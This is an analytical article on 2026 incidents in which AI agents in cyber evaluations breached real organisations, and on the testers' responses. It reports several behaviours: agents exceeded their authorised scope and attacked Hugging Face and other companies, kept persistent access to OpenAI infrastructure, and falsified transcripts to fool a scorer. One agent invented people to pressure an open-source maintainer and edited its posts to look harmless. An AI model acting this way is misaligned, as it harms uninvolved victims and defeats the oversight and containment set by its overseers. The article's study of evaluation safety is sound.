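OpenAI could not have learned from ExploitGym's scores that an agent could help break into a company. An agent given an impossible task would have scored zero, or received credit for a success it hadn't earned if it had submitted the flag it had worked out.

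### What the agents achieved together

The breach is the best evidence so far that large numbers of agents can coordinate an attack. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. The same agent later found a way to make the company's servers reveal data. After another agent reproduced the method, hundreds dropped other work to build on it. That afternoon, a third agent got its own code to run on the servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents that were established on the board when the attack began took part in it.

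They also divided the work. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents became recruiters and persuaded others with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' chances of passing. An agent working alone can't make that kind of sacrifice, because it has no one to pass the result to.

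How much coordination increased the agents' abilities is much less clear. They sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict, and they never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. Wijk and colleagues judge that even a very long-lived single agent probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones, but nobody tested one with the same total budget.

The agents needed previously unknown flaws in two organisations' systems, and nobody had told them which software to examine. That is closer to a real attacker's search than a test that supplies the target. But the agents also had 14 sets of user credentials that someone had left in a public dataset. Small (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". "Hardened" is OpenAI's description, and exposed credentials are a common weakness in companies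 whose systems are not hardened.

An earlier episode provides some evidence on persistence. On 26 June, agents in another ExploitGym evaluation took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and created a lasting account there. They kept control for about nine days, although they weren't very stealthy. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the system offline on 5 July, after the agents' traffic crashed it.

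The records of the July breach are unusually full but not entirely reliable. The agents researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, again to fool the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small falsified parts. Some messages are missing. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI models that often made mistakes, and the reading still used about $400,000 worth of model time. The investigators also agreed not to examine how far the security compromise extended or whether the agents had attacked anyone else.

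### A maintainer who refused

Later in July, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges to compare the ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run, out of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs between them.

The runs were not independent, so these figures are a poor basis for comparing the models. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. OpenAI says Sol used a login token that another developer's agent had left in public.

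In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. The agent researched the project's maintainers, the people who approve changes to the code. It then invented several people and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code.

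This is mixed evidence on target selection. The agent identified the people whose approval it needed and adapted its approach to them, which hardly any scored test would have measured. But the flag was inside a simulated network, and attacking a real project was at best a roundabout way to get it. A mistake in the instructions had led some agents to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI says the mistake can't fully explain why agents went outside that scope, because agents in other runs did so even though they had what they needed.

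The evidence on deception is stronger. Nobody told the agent to lie, and it kept up the false identities over a series of steps. Open internet access and the lack of cyber classifiers made an attack possible, and the programmer Simon Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under those conditions. But the conditions don't explain why this agent invented people, since it could have used the same access only to download tools.

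One refusal is weak evidence of how often such an attack would work. If maintainers rejected 90% of these approaches, an attacker who tried 20 projects would have about an 88% chance of getting into at least one ($1-0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$).

### Repeating the attack in a simulation

AISI then built a simulation to see whether other models would do the same. The models worked in isolation, without internet access, and began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 completed none in a smaller set of tests.

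Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* says that Astra sometimes recognised an action as out of scope but went ahead because it thought the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

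In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never had, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results can be correct, because a model may respect limits in one situation and not in another. AISI's figure also counts completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. If two models each start attacks in half their runs, but one completes a tenth of those attacks and the other completes six tenths, they will score 5% and 30%. Skill is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often.

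The 29.2% does not estimate how often Astra would attack outsiders during an ordinary test, because AISI started the models at a point where earlier agents had got stuck, which is when they seem most likely to look elsewhere. The figure also depends on how easily the simulated reviewers were fooled, and the one real maintainer whom an agent pressed in July was not fooled. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

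### Three breaches that the victims had not noticed

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations in six runs, from test environments operated by Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available.

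The agents mostly used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address happened to match the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. A research model that couldn't reach its assigned target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one.

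That last case looks like the cheap, indiscriminate approach that some researchers expect from criminals. As target selection, it was no better than the attack on Hugging Face, because its victim had nothing to do with the flag.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but rejected it, partly because it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was simulated. The research model stopped. Anthropic cautions that three separate accidents can't show whether newer models behave better.

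When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. The sample is tiny, but it supports the suspicion that published reports of criminal attacks make AI attackers look easier to detect than they are.

### What a criminal would do differently

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* separates the danger of criminals using a model from the danger of a model acting without authorisation. The accidents are direct evidence of unauthorised action and indirect evidence of criminal use. A criminal would order the attack, so GPT-5.5's score of zero in the simulation is no evidence that it would fail or refuse if told to deceive a maintainer. A completed attack is more informative because it shows that the model has the skill.

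A directed attack could be more effective than these accidents, because a criminal could choose a victim worth robbing, tell the agents to stay hidden and help them when they got stuck. At Hugging Face, the agents tried to hide their actions from an automatic scorer, but Wijk and colleagues saw no case in which they falsified transcripts to fool people. Their behavior is therefore weak evidence of how well they could avoid a security team.

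In other respects the test agents had advantages over a criminal's. OpenAI supplied the computing power for tens of thousands of them, and the main model was one that no outsider could use. A criminal would have to pay for the agents and either get past the safeguards on a public model or use a weaker model without safeguards. The accidents also don't show that agents can choose profitable victims, because all of them had been told to find a flag, not to make money. Mythos 5 did try to get money, but only to pay for a phone number while it was setting up its attack, and it failed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't get the information they were looking for.

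### The price of a realistic test

To see whom an agent would choose to attack, testers have to let it choose from many organisations and people. On the open internet, these are real and haven't agreed to take part. AISI had allowed internet access because human attackers have it. It acknowledges that it judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

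Isolating a test environment from the internet protects outsiders but removes part of what the test should measure. Zero Energy ran offline, so its agents could not search for an easier company, deceive an employee on a public website or recruit agents from another run. A high score there is evidence of skill inside a network, but the test could not measure how well a model chooses victims.

An environment can also be less isolated than its owners think. OpenAI and Anthropic both intended to keep their agents off the open internet. Even rare failures matter when developers run so many tests. At the rate Anthropic found, about one intrusion per 23,500 runs, another 100,000 runs would produce about four more.

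Making a closed range more realistic has a drawback. Test networks often contain convincing companies and websites, so an agent that reaches a real company by accident may take it for part of the exercise. Anthropic's instructions made this mistake more likely by ruling out internet access. Simulations also have a different problem, because an agent that suspects nothing is real may do things it would not do to actual people.

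Simulating outsiders lets testers repeat an attack many times without involving real people, as AISI did with Astra, but testers then have to decide how suspicious a simulated maintainer should be. An organisation can also test agents on its own systems. When AISI searched its research platform for weaknesses, one of its methods required a researcher to approve each action before it ran. This tests agents on real flaws at low risk, but an agent that needs approval for every step isn't choosing targets alone.

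### What the testers changed

AISI now requires a reason for giving agents internet access. It is adding finer network controls to its ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that, for Zero Energy, AISI also monitored the agents separately to keep them within the test's limits. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of a problem, and plans to monitor transcripts continuously and check its outside testers more rigorously. OpenAI plans to tighten the limits on its research network, regularly run automated attempts to break its own defences, and monitor the agents' written reasoning. It also intends to agree on scope, internet access and stopping conditions with the outside organisations that test its models.

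Checking all routes to the internet beforehand would probably have prevented Anthropic's breaches, because the route was open. It would have helped much less against OpenAI's agents, which exploited previously unknown flaws. Monitoring might have caught those agents sooner, but the alert on 27 June achieved little because the staff who investigated it let the evaluation continue. Siddik recommends deciding before a test who can pause it and who must notify outsiders.

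Unlike a classifier that blocks hacking, a monitor needn't lower the score, because it can let permitted attacks continue and stop only those that leave the range. OpenAI says the system-level safeguards in its products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe.

AISI is also checking that its tasks can be solved by the intended route. This should remove one trigger for such incidents, since impossible or apparently impossible tasks played a part in both its own and OpenAI's. But agents working for a real attacker often hit dead ends, and how they respond is part of the danger. Testers will seldom see that response if every task has a solution that a strong model can find.

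Clearer instructions help, but testers can't rely on them. Anthropic thinks its agents would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. Astra had such an explanation in AISI's simulation but sometimes attacked anyway. AISI concludes that containment should not depend on a model staying within its limits.

METR wants independent researchers to investigate accidents like these, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether the planned fixes address the cause. METR's work on the Hugging Face breach did not cover either question. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.
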